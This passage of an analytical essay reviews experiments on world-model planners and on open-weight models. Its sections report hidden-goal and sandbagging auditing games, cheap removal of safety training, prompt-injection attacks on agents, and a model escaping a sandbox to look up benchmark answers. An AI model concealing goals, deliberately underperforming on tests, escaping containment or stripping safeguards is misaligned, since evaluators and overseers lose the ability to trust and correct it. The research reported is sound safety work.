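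Laboratories with closed models do stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes. It also notes that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture. But this interest does not explain why Bengio, who runs a nonprofit, has the same fears, and LeCun himself describes Bengio as useful to the lobbyists rather than as one of them. OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies LeCun accused in 2023, both signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights.

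Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's statement that the company "has never advocated for a ban" on open-weights models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. LeCun could still object that such a rule would be harder for open models to meet. A company with a closed model can rely partly on filters and customer monitoring to pass, while an open model would have to be safe even after someone removed every safeguard. If nobody can build a strong model that meets that standard, the tests would in effect ban strong open models.

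## Experiments on planners with built-in constraints

Researchers have now built the central parts of the design LeCun described in 2022, a world model and a planner that uses it to search for good actions, but much less of the safety machinery. The best-known planners mainly minimize the distance between the predicted result and an image of the goal, and they have guardrails only where another team has added them. The experiments therefore mostly test whether a planner can rely on a learned world model, as every guardrail in the design would have to.

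### What the planners can do so far

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta published V-JEPA 2 in 2025. It learned to predict from video, and a version called V-JEPA 2-AC also predicts the effects of a robot arm's actions. Given a picture of the desired result, the planner searches for movements that lead there. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to choose each action, while a planner that predicts every pixel takes about four minutes. Even 16 seconds is far too slow for a robot holding a knife to react when a child runs into the kitchen.

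Success depends heavily on the task. *D-JEPA* (2026) reports that, with the same V-JEPA 2-AC planner, an improved world model raised success on two tasks with a physical arm from 64% to 81%. The planner in *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, solved 86.1% of 108 robot-arm problems, while V-JEPA 2.1 solved 35.2% and failed every problem that involved placing an object. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tested a real robot on grasping, lifting, and picking and placing objects. Larger world models generally did better, and success generally fell as the tasks got harder.

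LeWorldModel, which LeCun and four colleagues released in 2026, learns directly from camera images. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often a single plan works when the machine carries it out to the end. LeWorldModel's plans succeeded 82% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into position and 64% at moving a cube with a simulated arm.

Longer tasks are much harder. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) used LeWorldModel to drive simulated vehicles to a spot shown in a picture. The model succeeded 97 to 100% of the time when the spot was about a metre away, 30 to 33% of the time at 2.4 metres, and at most 21% of the time at 4 metres. The routes also differed, so distance may not be the only cause of the decline.

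LeCun proposes hierarchical planning for long tasks, as in his example of the trip to Paris. *H-JEPA* (2026), which he co-wrote, describes a planner whose upper levels predict in coarser steps and set subgoals for the levels below. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that this planner got a simulated four-legged robot through a maze about 68% of the time and moved a cube to its target about 49% of the time.

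### Plans that work only in the prediction

Most of these planners search with the cross-entropy method. In the version Tian and colleagues tested, the planner samples 300 action sequences at random and uses the world model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and samples 300 new sequences that resemble them. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the sequences it has converged on.

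A sequence can get a low predicted cost because it is good or because the world model is wrong about it:

predicted cost = true cost − optimism

Suppose one plan has a true cost of 4, which the model predicts correctly, and another has a true cost of 9, which the model predicts to be 3. The planner chooses the second plan, even though it is worse. This is model exploitation, and it can happen without any intention to deceive, because a procedure that keeps whatever scores best will also keep plans that score well only because the model mispredicted their cost.

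Byrnes's point about trained cost networks applies here too. The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to find such an error. The cross-entropy method adds to the problem because, once it has found a plan that scores well due to an error, it generates more plans like that one.

In November 2026 Tian and colleagues measured how often a planner solved a problem and then lost the solution by continuing to search. They ran the plan from every round of the search in a simulator, not just the final plan. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method, using three world models that LeCun had helped to create.

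The clearest case was DINO-WM, an older world model, on a task called Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling throughout. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

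| World model | Task | Problems solved in some round | Lost by the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 122 | 64 (52%) |
| LeWorldModel | Moving a two-joint arm | 137 | 64 (47%) |
| LeWorldModel | Moving a cube | 152 | 25 (16%) |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 104 | 15 (14%) |
| LeWorldModel | Pushing a T-shaped block | 178 | 15 (8%) |
| DINO-WM | Simple maze | 50 | 0 (0%) |

These rows all use the cross-entropy method. Of all 13 combinations, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. So exploitation is common but far from universal, and its severity depends on the world model and task.

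LeCun has suggested that future machines could predict how reliable their own predictions are. Tian and colleagues tried simple ways of doing this, which worked poorly. On Wall, the predicted cost separated good plans from bad ones about as well as chance. So did a measure of how unfamiliar the predicted ending looked, because the search had found plans whose predicted endings looked normal. But penalising plans on which five world models disagreed raised success from 39% to 61%.

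Much of the trouble on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The world model learned both and still passed the usual accuracy check. When Tian and colleagues trained it further on corrected positions, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. It is reassuring that people could fix the flaw once they knew about it, but a little alarming that the search had been exploiting an undetected data error in a published system.

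### Attempts to repair the planner

Tian and colleagues also found a fix that doesn't require knowing about the data error. They trained a small network to estimate how much movement would connect two consecutive predicted states. If a plan includes a movement of ten units but the network estimates only four from the predicted states, the planner adds a penalty for the mismatch. On Wall this raised success from 39% to 76%, and it added at most 3.1% to the planning time. The penalty did not significantly improve the planners that had been losing few problems, and on one block-pushing task success was lower with it, at 52% instead of 67%.

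Replanning also hides much of the problem. On Wall, with each search cut off after ten rounds, the ordinary planner solved 88% of the problems within two plans. LeCun's design also replans, so allowing replanning makes the test fairer, at least where a bad first plan does no lasting harm.

Instead of sampling, some planners use LeCun's search method, which adjusts a plan in the direction that lowers its predicted cost. Liu and colleagues examined this method in H-JEPA, running plans from 720 saved moments in the maze task. During the first 10 adjustments, the real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The gap between real and predicted error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

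The same world model compared plans much more accurately when it had not been used to optimise them. When Liu and colleagues gave it eight recorded action sequences, it picked the best 27% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Given eight plans from its own long search, it picked the best 12% of the time, no better than guessing.

Their planner, CriticJEPA, therefore limits the world model's role. A separate network learns from recorded behaviour to propose sensible plans for a given goal, and the world model chooses among them. The planner may then make a few small adjustments, but is penalised for straying far from the proposal. The success rate in the maze rose from 67.6% to 89.1% with about 1/26 of the computation. On one version of the block-pushing task, it rose from 43.3% to 57.3%.

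In these tasks, avoiding unfamiliar plans improved the planner's performance, contrary to Byrnes's worry that it would cripple a machine. The planner also did better on 50 new start and goal positions, but these were new trips through a maze, and the recorded data already contained the kinds of movement they required.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, with LeCun as a co-author, tried to repair the world model itself. They define the gap between model and simulator as

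gap = real distance from the goal − predicted distance from the goal

A large gap means the plan is worse than the model predicts. The first method was to run the planner's own bad plans in a simulator and train the model on what happened. This helped only in the simple maze. Success stayed at 76% on block pushing and 80% on Wall.

Their other method worked better. They shifted each state and action in recorded examples slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, then trained the model to predict the correct result anyway. Success rose to 92% on block pushing and 96% on Wall, and from 68% to 98% in the simple maze. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that engineers can refine these systems, although the failure of the obvious method suggests that refinement may take more than collecting failures and retraining.

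Agrawal and colleagues also found practically no gap for the cross-entropy method, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues. The choice of task probably explains the difference. Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap with DINO-WM in the simple maze, one of the two combinations in which Tian and colleagues found no lost problems. On Wall, the same world model and search method lost half of the problems.

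A much smaller experiment supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) gave a planner 4, 8 or 12 adjustments at one decision, and it solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 problems respectively. The extra adjustments never turned a failure into a success, but every change in outcome came from a single scene.

### How errors grow with the length of a plan

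In June 2026 Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, proved a limit on how much a JEPA planner can lose through an imperfect world model. They measure the loss as regret, the difference between the best possible plan's chance of reaching the goal and that of the plan the machine picks. For a plan of *T* steps,

expected regret ≤ 2 × T × c × √R

Here *R* measures the world model's error on the true transitions between states, for the action it models least accurately. The constant *c* depends on how common the starting and goal states are.

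If *c* is 1 and √*R* is 0.01, a one-step plan loses at most 2 percentage points and a ten-step plan at most 20. At 50 steps the limit reaches 100 points, so it no longer guarantees anything. Because the limit depends on the square root of *R*, keeping the limit fixed requires cutting *R* to a quarter for a plan twice as long and to a hundredth for a plan ten times as long.

This is an upper limit, so real planners may do much better. Of the assumptions behind it, the most doubtful for safety is that each state and action lead to exactly one next state. Cui and colleagues say this matches real dynamic systems, and it roughly does for a block on a table. But a robot that sees a person standing by a door can't tell from the image whether the person will walk through it, which is why LeCun wanted a world model that produces several possible futures. The proof also assumes that the planner finds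 the plan with the lowest predicted cost, that no action makes the goal states more likely on average than another does, and that the model was trained with a modified version of the usual JEPA objective.

The theorem depends on the action the world model predicts worst, so it gives little assurance about a model that predicts common actions almost perfectly but one rare action badly, even though a search might exploit that rare action.

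Cui and colleagues also tested DINO-WM on block pushing at increasing planning horizons. The success rate was 64.0% at a horizon of 25, 24.7% at 50 and 6.7% at 75. Combining information from two layers of the network raised these rates to 74.7%, 33.3% and 14.0%. The steep fall in success at longer horizons is consistent with the theorem, although it doesn't show that errors grow in exact proportion to the horizon.

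### A shield for parking vehicles

A prediction error can make a planner miss its goal, which is a nuisance, but it can also hide a danger. *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical case in which a robot loses track of an obstacle.

Kim and colleagues built the most complete guardrail for a JEPA planner among these experiments. The planner must park a simulated car, or a tractor with a trailer, without hitting anything, leaving the permitted area or jackknifing. They left LeWorldModel unchanged and added two trained networks. One turns the model's abstract predictions into positions and angles, and the other marks unsafe areas in the current camera image.

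The researchers then measured the errors in the predicted motion on 1,000 recorded drives that they had kept out of the training. They compared the predicted and actual positions at every step, scaled the errors to make them comparable, and recorded the largest error in each drive. They used the 951st smallest of these 1,000 errors as a safety margin. The planner widens every predicted path by that margin and rejects a movement if any position inside the widened path would break a rule.

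The shield also handles cases where no acceptable plan remains. It approves a movement only if the vehicle could safely stop afterwards. If it rejects the next movement, the vehicle follows the last approved sequence, which ends in a stop.

The method comes with a guarantee:

P(no rule broken at any checked moment of the plan) ≥ 95%

It assumes that a safe stop is available at the start, that the system's estimate of the obstacles is conservative, and that the obstacles don't move. It covers only the end of each 0.2-second block of movement, not every instant in between. It also applies to a plan that the vehicle follows without replanning, but in the tests the vehicle replanned after every block.

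The most important assumption is that the plan resembles the recorded drives used to set the margin. Model exploitation could make this assumption fail, because the drives came from expert drivers or an existing controller, while the planner compares hundreds of candidates and favours those with the best predicted results. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold for all the candidates at once, and that applying it to the chosen plan requires this extra assumption.

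The shield allowed no violations in 288 trials, and the vehicles parked successfully in 84.4% of the car trials, 82.3% of the trailer trials and 99.0% of the trials in a photorealistic copy of a real car park. Without the shield, 34.4% of the trailer trials were unsafe and only 60.4% succeeded, so in this case the added safety did not reduce performance. However, zero violations in 288 trials is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%, which would be too high for vehicles that park every day.

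Kim and colleagues also tried something closer to LeCun's weighted penalty. A trained network estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle, and any plan predicted to hit something received a large extra cost. With this version, 36.5% of the car trials and 41.7% of the trailer trials were unsafe. The shield also had a safety margin and better information about the vehicle's motion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between penalties and hard constraints. But it shows that a planner with a guardrail term in its cost can still be very unsafe.

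The experiments also gave some support to LeCun's criticism of training by example. The team fine-tuned a large robot model from Nvidia to park by imitating good drives. The model parked the car every time in situations it had trained on but only 15.6% of the time in new ones, and 77.1% of the trials in new situations were unsafe. The shielded planner stayed within its rules in the same new situations.

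### Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Unlike parking rules, most of what people want from an AI agent on a computer is hard to state as distances and angles. Some researchers therefore use a language model as the world model and describe both the predictions and the rules in words. Their experiments test the idea of checking predicted consequences before acting, but they do not test JEPA.

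*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) puts such a check around a computer-operating agent that runs on GPT-4o. Before each action, a second language model predicts the immediate result and any later problems, and compares both with a list of rules. In one example, an agent gets a project running by changing the computer's main version of Python, but this breaks other programs that need the old version. If the predicted risk is too high, the system blocks the action and prompts the agent to revise its plan, with an explanation of the problem.

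On OS-Harm, a set of ordinary computer tasks with safety traps, the share of tasks in which the agent kept the rules rose from 87% to 99%. On WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The share of tasks completed successfully also rose on both, from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. These gains are large, but a language model judged whether the agent kept the rules, and the results depend on which model serves as the predictor. On OS-Harm, the agent kept the rules in 98% and 99% of tasks with the best two language models, compared with 92 to 94% with four others, which barely changed how many tasks it finished.

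In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues examined where such gains come from. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without outside predictions. In the second, it could ask a world model about an action but could ignore the answer. In the third, the system checked proposed actions and blocked those with a predicted risk until the agent proposed an acceptable one. They ran four agent models in two environments, one with office-style digital work and one with simulated household tasks.

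| Agent model | Safety score, digital work: no predictions → blocking | Task completion, digital work: no predictions → blocking | Confirmed safe success, household: no predictions → blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

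Blocking made all four agents safer at digital work, but GLM-5.3-Flash finished noticeably less of it. The share of household tasks completed with confirmed safety rose only for Gemini-3.7-Flash, though GPT-5.6-Terra's share also rises slightly if one leaves out the cases that the benchmark could not settle. In digital work, blocking used about 6.3 times as many tokens as acting without predictions, and in household tasks it used about 3.2 times as many.

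Optional advice helped much less. On digital tasks, it lowered the safety scores of two agents and raised those of the other two slightly. When agents asked for a prediction on these tasks, they usually changed their action, but safety improved in at most 20% of those cases. This favours LeCun's view that a guardrail should constrain what the machine does rather than just inform it.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven language models as predictors on recorded tasks and found that their predictions were often poor. Some missed many of the dangerous cases but still had good overall accuracy, because most actions are harmless and a predictor can score well by calling everything safe. Several also missed far more dangerous cases when they had to look multiple actions ahead.

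Corrupting the predictions produced the strangest results. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, replacing the feedback with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little has few chances to break rules, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score. Part of the measured benefit of a predictive guardrail may also come from interrupting the agent.

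They also replaced the predictor with a trial of each action in an isolated copy of the environment. That removes most of the guesswork about the next step, but the safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the tasks. A sequence of actions can end badly even when each action passes its own check. LeCun's planner scores whole sequences, which might help, but only as far ahead as its world model is accurate.

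Zhao's team took its prediction method from SafePred, so its more mixed results probably reflect different agents and harder tasks. Many of the SafePred tests involved hidden instructions from attackers, which a second model can often recognise immediately, while leaving a kitchen safe after cooking requires more foresight.

### What small machines can show about powerful ones

The results support part of the critics' theoretical worry that a planner would search out the errors in whatever it uses to judge its plans. Planners from LeCun's own circle do this using only repeated sampling. Because the effect comes from selection rather than intelligence, there is little reason to expect it to disappear in a more capable machine.

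It is harder to say whether the problem would get worse with a more capable machine. Such a machine would have a better world model, with fewer errors to exploit, but it would also search more thoroughly. In the experiments, bigger world models made the RoboJEPA robot more successful, while doubling the length of the search made DINO-WM less successful on Wall. Nobody has measured which effect is larger when the world model and the search grow together.

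Byrnes's version of the argument concerns a trained network that scores human welfare, which nobody has tested. Most of these planners use a simple distance as their cost function. The closest case is the obstacle-distance network in the parking experiments. More than a third of the car trials were still unsafe with that network, even though distance to an obstacle is far easier to learn than human welfare.

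The repairs are encouraging, but they benefited from easy conditions. Tian and colleagues could run a bad plan 30 times in a simulator and compare the results, for a task where the worst outcome was a misplaced cube. The same approach would work for most household tasks, given a good enough simulator. It is much less clear how anyone would apply it to a plan that involves persuading people or running a power grid.

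The experiments provide no evidence for or against instrumental convergence. Their world models represent blocks, walls, doors and vehicles, but none of the tasks includes a person who might switch the machine off, so the planners had no opportunity to resist shutdown. Researchers could run a first test with little effort by adding a simulated person and an off switch to one of these environments, putting a guardrail on the switch, and counting how often a longer search finds some other way to keep the person from reaching it.

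## Experiments on what access to weights reveals and permits

Access to a model's weights lets outsiders inspect the model and retrain it. The many-eyes argument depends on how much outsiders learn from inspection, while critics of open release worry about how people will retrain the model. Experiments since 2025 suggest that inspection helps less than the many-eyes argument requires, and that retraining removes safeguards about as easily as critics feared.

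### Searching for a hidden goal

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a flaw, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, the game shows whether the auditors' methods work.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025, using a model with a goal it had learned to keep secret. The goal was a kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the trainers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the goal.

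People can play a given game only once, so Anthropic had AI agents replay it many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they won 42% of the time. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, which may have inflated these win rates.

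Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were key to winning the game. Interpretability tools show what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and they need its weights. People who download an open-weight model can use these tools but usually can't search the training data, because companies seldom publish it. The game therefore supports publishing weights and data together more strongly than it supports publishing weights alone.

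### Fifty-six flawed models

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to know which tools help in general, so they built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include always flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to them. They made all 56 from Meta's Llama 3.3, which they could alter because Meta had published the weights.

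An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each attempt it listed ten suspected behaviours, and the attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which suspicion was correct.

| What the investigator could use | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
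| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus starting the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful set-ups used a second language model to generate many varied prompts, and did not involve looking inside the model being audited. On the models that were easiest to audit, five tools that do look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that the researchers had trained more thoroughly to hide their behaviour, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. One reason was that models the investigator had pushed towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the investigator then followed up.

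Looking inside the model did help greatly in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, and 14 with a tool that describes the internal activity in words. But giving the model raw text to continue worked in 15. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools exposed this. Having the model write the user's messages exposed it in nearly every attempt on two of its versions, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

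These results seem to weaken the claim that outsiders need weights, but the best tools still require more than a chat window. Someone with the weights can give a model any text in any format. Customers of a closed model can do this only if the company allows it, which it could do without publishing the weights. For the flaws in AuditBench, the main benefit of having the weights seems to be the freedom to run the model in unusual ways.

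The hardest models to audit were trained on examples of their behaviour and then penalised for admitting it. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Of the models tested, these are probably the closest to a system with its own goal and a reason to hide it, although Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future ones. They also warn that a narrow behaviour planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

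### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, is a more serious problem than flattery because developers use those tests to decide what precautions a model needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI.

The auditors received five models. Two hid their abilities, and the other three did not but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours and could read the models' internal activity, but they classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two models that hid their abilities and wrongly flagged all three that did not. Flipping a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. With another 80 person-hours and permission to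 retrain the models, the auditors got two right.

Reading the models' internal activity was more useful than reading their answers. A deception detector correctly flagged one of the deceptive models. But the odd habits also triggered it, and the auditors had no good way to tell when to trust it.

The team that made the models was trying to fool the auditors, so the game is closer to the case of a malicious developer than to that of a flaw that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues think a model that reasons its way into sandbagging might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the auditors. Access to the weights and several weeks of expert labour were not enough in this game, which is a reason to doubt that volunteers would find such flaws after a release.

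### Reading individual neurons

Better tools could change this, and some of the most promising work depends on open models. For years, many researchers believed that language models represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron, one of the network's basic calculating units, which would make the neurons hard to interpret. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

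Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this evidence. He studied Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, and estimates that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He reports similar results for far larger models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model.

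Other people could check related claims quickly because so many models are open. By late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) had tested 23 open models to measure how many neurons each needs at every token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Within each of the four families of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So explaining a single word from a large model means following a great many neurons, even if each one has one clear job.

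Other researchers were more dismissive. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be about right, because they measure different things. Knowing what each neuron responds to seems necessary for understanding a model, but it isn't enough. An honest model presumably also has neurons that respond to tests, supervisors and off switches, so finding such neurons doesn't show that a model has a hidden goal. To find a hidden goal, auditors have to work out how the model uses its neurons together, and the auditing games suggest that they often can't yet.

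### How easily safeguards come off

The findings so far are relevant to loss of control because the auditors were looking for things a model hides from its users. Research on removing safeguards is mostly about misuse, and tests whether a person can make a model help with something its developer trained it to refuse.

Removing a model's safety training has been cheap for years for people with access to its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews early experiments, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Safety training doesn't seem much harder to remove from newer and larger models. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), researchers altered an open model with 320 billion parameters. Of 799 test prompts, the model refused 546 only before the alteration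 and two only after it.

AISI reached a similar conclusion when it tested the hacking skills of leading open models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, and the safeguards barely hindered the tests. The best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Hacking skills that companies guard behind filters and customer checks may therefore become available without those protections within months. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) raises the same worry about terrorists, because nobody can recall a model once they have downloaded it.

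Closed models can have this weakness too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that companies introduce it when they let customers fine-tune a closed model, so restricting open weights doesn't solve the underlying problem. FAR.AI compared four closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Keeping weights private therefore makes strong safeguards possible, but some companies haven't built them. With a closed model, unlike an open one, the company can still improve the safeguards after somebody breaks them.

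None of this shows that open models are more likely to pursue goals of their own. A model that doesn't refuse requests does more of what its user asks, which is close to the opposite of loss of control. But developers might also use fine-tuning to make a model accept correction or shutdown, and someone with the weights could presumably undo that too.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records, for example, might weaken protections it wanted to keep. The studies behind this warning are about safety training in general, so it is only a guess that a trained willingness to be switched off would be equally fragile. This would be worth testing before anyone relies on such training in a model they plan to release.

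### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can try to make safeguards harder to remove. Z.ai, a Chinese company, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Testing before release is sensible, but extra refusals do little good if people can remove them afterwards.

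Researchers have therefore looked for training methods that survive tampering, mostly without success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that others could consistently undo the existing techniques with at most a few hundred steps of further training.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) tests a different kind of defence, which lets an attacker remove the model's refusals but puts errors in its answers to harmful requests that make them useless. In seven of the eight models tested, between 51% and 90% of such answers had a fatal flaw after an attack. One of the seven had already produced fatal flaws 45% of the time without the defence, so the defence doesn't account for all of the flaws in that model's answers. The paper also cautions that a high failure rate per answer doesn't show that the defence would stop someone who keeps asking.

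The defence might work against careless criminals, but it trains a model to give convincing false answers under certain conditions, which is the behaviour the auditors in the games were looking for. If developers start training models to deceive attackers, auditors will find it harder to distinguish this from deception that nobody intended.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues had more success with models that never learned the dangerous material. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. To find these documents, they searched for a list of keywords, and in some versions they then used a small trained classifier to select which of the flagged documents to remove. The strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents intended for the main stage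 of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on related scientific text. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Unlike those defences, the filtering also withstood ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text.

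O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about this result. They think the real obstacle would be getting good training material, because someone who can run a few hundred steps of training can usually run thousands more. Their models were small, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A filtered model could also use information given in a prompt, and no defence they tried withstood a combination of attacks.

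Moonshot tried a version of this on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related data from the model's further training and kept the general coding material, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

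| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot succeeded by its own standard, because the cuts kept the new model behind DeepSeek's, which it would otherwise have overtaken. The cuts also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the uncut version had gained 57.2 points over K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement probably came from general programming skill, which is hard to remove from a model that people want for programming.

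The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is also loose. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 originally learned about hacking probably remained in the new model. Anyone can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, so outsiders can test how quickly further training restores the missing 9.5 points.

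Filtering is mainly a defence against misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because knowledge about a virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents, which developers can leave out, while a tendency such as being rude or going along with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack afterwards. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the argument about instrumental convergence, because a planner can work out that being switched off would stop it from finishing its job even if it has never read stories about rebellious robots.

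Missing knowledge could still make loss of control less likely by limiting what a machine can do. An agent that is bad at hacking will find it harder to escape a sandbox. Constantin notes that K3 escaped from one in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. But the filtered K3.1 Pro scores more than twice as high as K3 at hacking.

### Whether people can repair what they find

The one encouraging result of the sandbagging game was that training on a single correct answer from the relevant test made both sandbagging models perform at full strength. Detecting them was harder, because the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training before testing a model, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

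The repair worked only when the training example came from the kind of task on which the model was underperforming, so the person making the repair has to guess which tasks those are. The other team in the game had also trained the models to hide their abilities until they received a password. A model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own may be harder to fix, and getting it to answer test questions properly would not remove those reasons.

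Many of the models in AuditBench at first readily admitted to their hidden behaviours. To make the audits harder, Sheshadri and colleagues took conversations in which a model had confessed, rewrote them without the confession and trained the models on the result. The models then confessed much less but kept the behaviours. A developer who tries to repair a flaw by training away every visible sign of it could likewise hide it by mistake.

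Repairs may soon take much less human work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude, working by itself, trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and flattery. Automation like this would help volunteers without a laboratory's staff. It would also make it easier to improve a score without fixing the underlying problem, so people who hadn't seen the training would need to do a new audit of the repaired model.

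Even a genuine repair may not last in an open model. *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier research finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact underneath. If bad tendencies work the same way, a company that adapts a repaired model could bring the flaw back without knowing it had existed.

### The same benefit without public release

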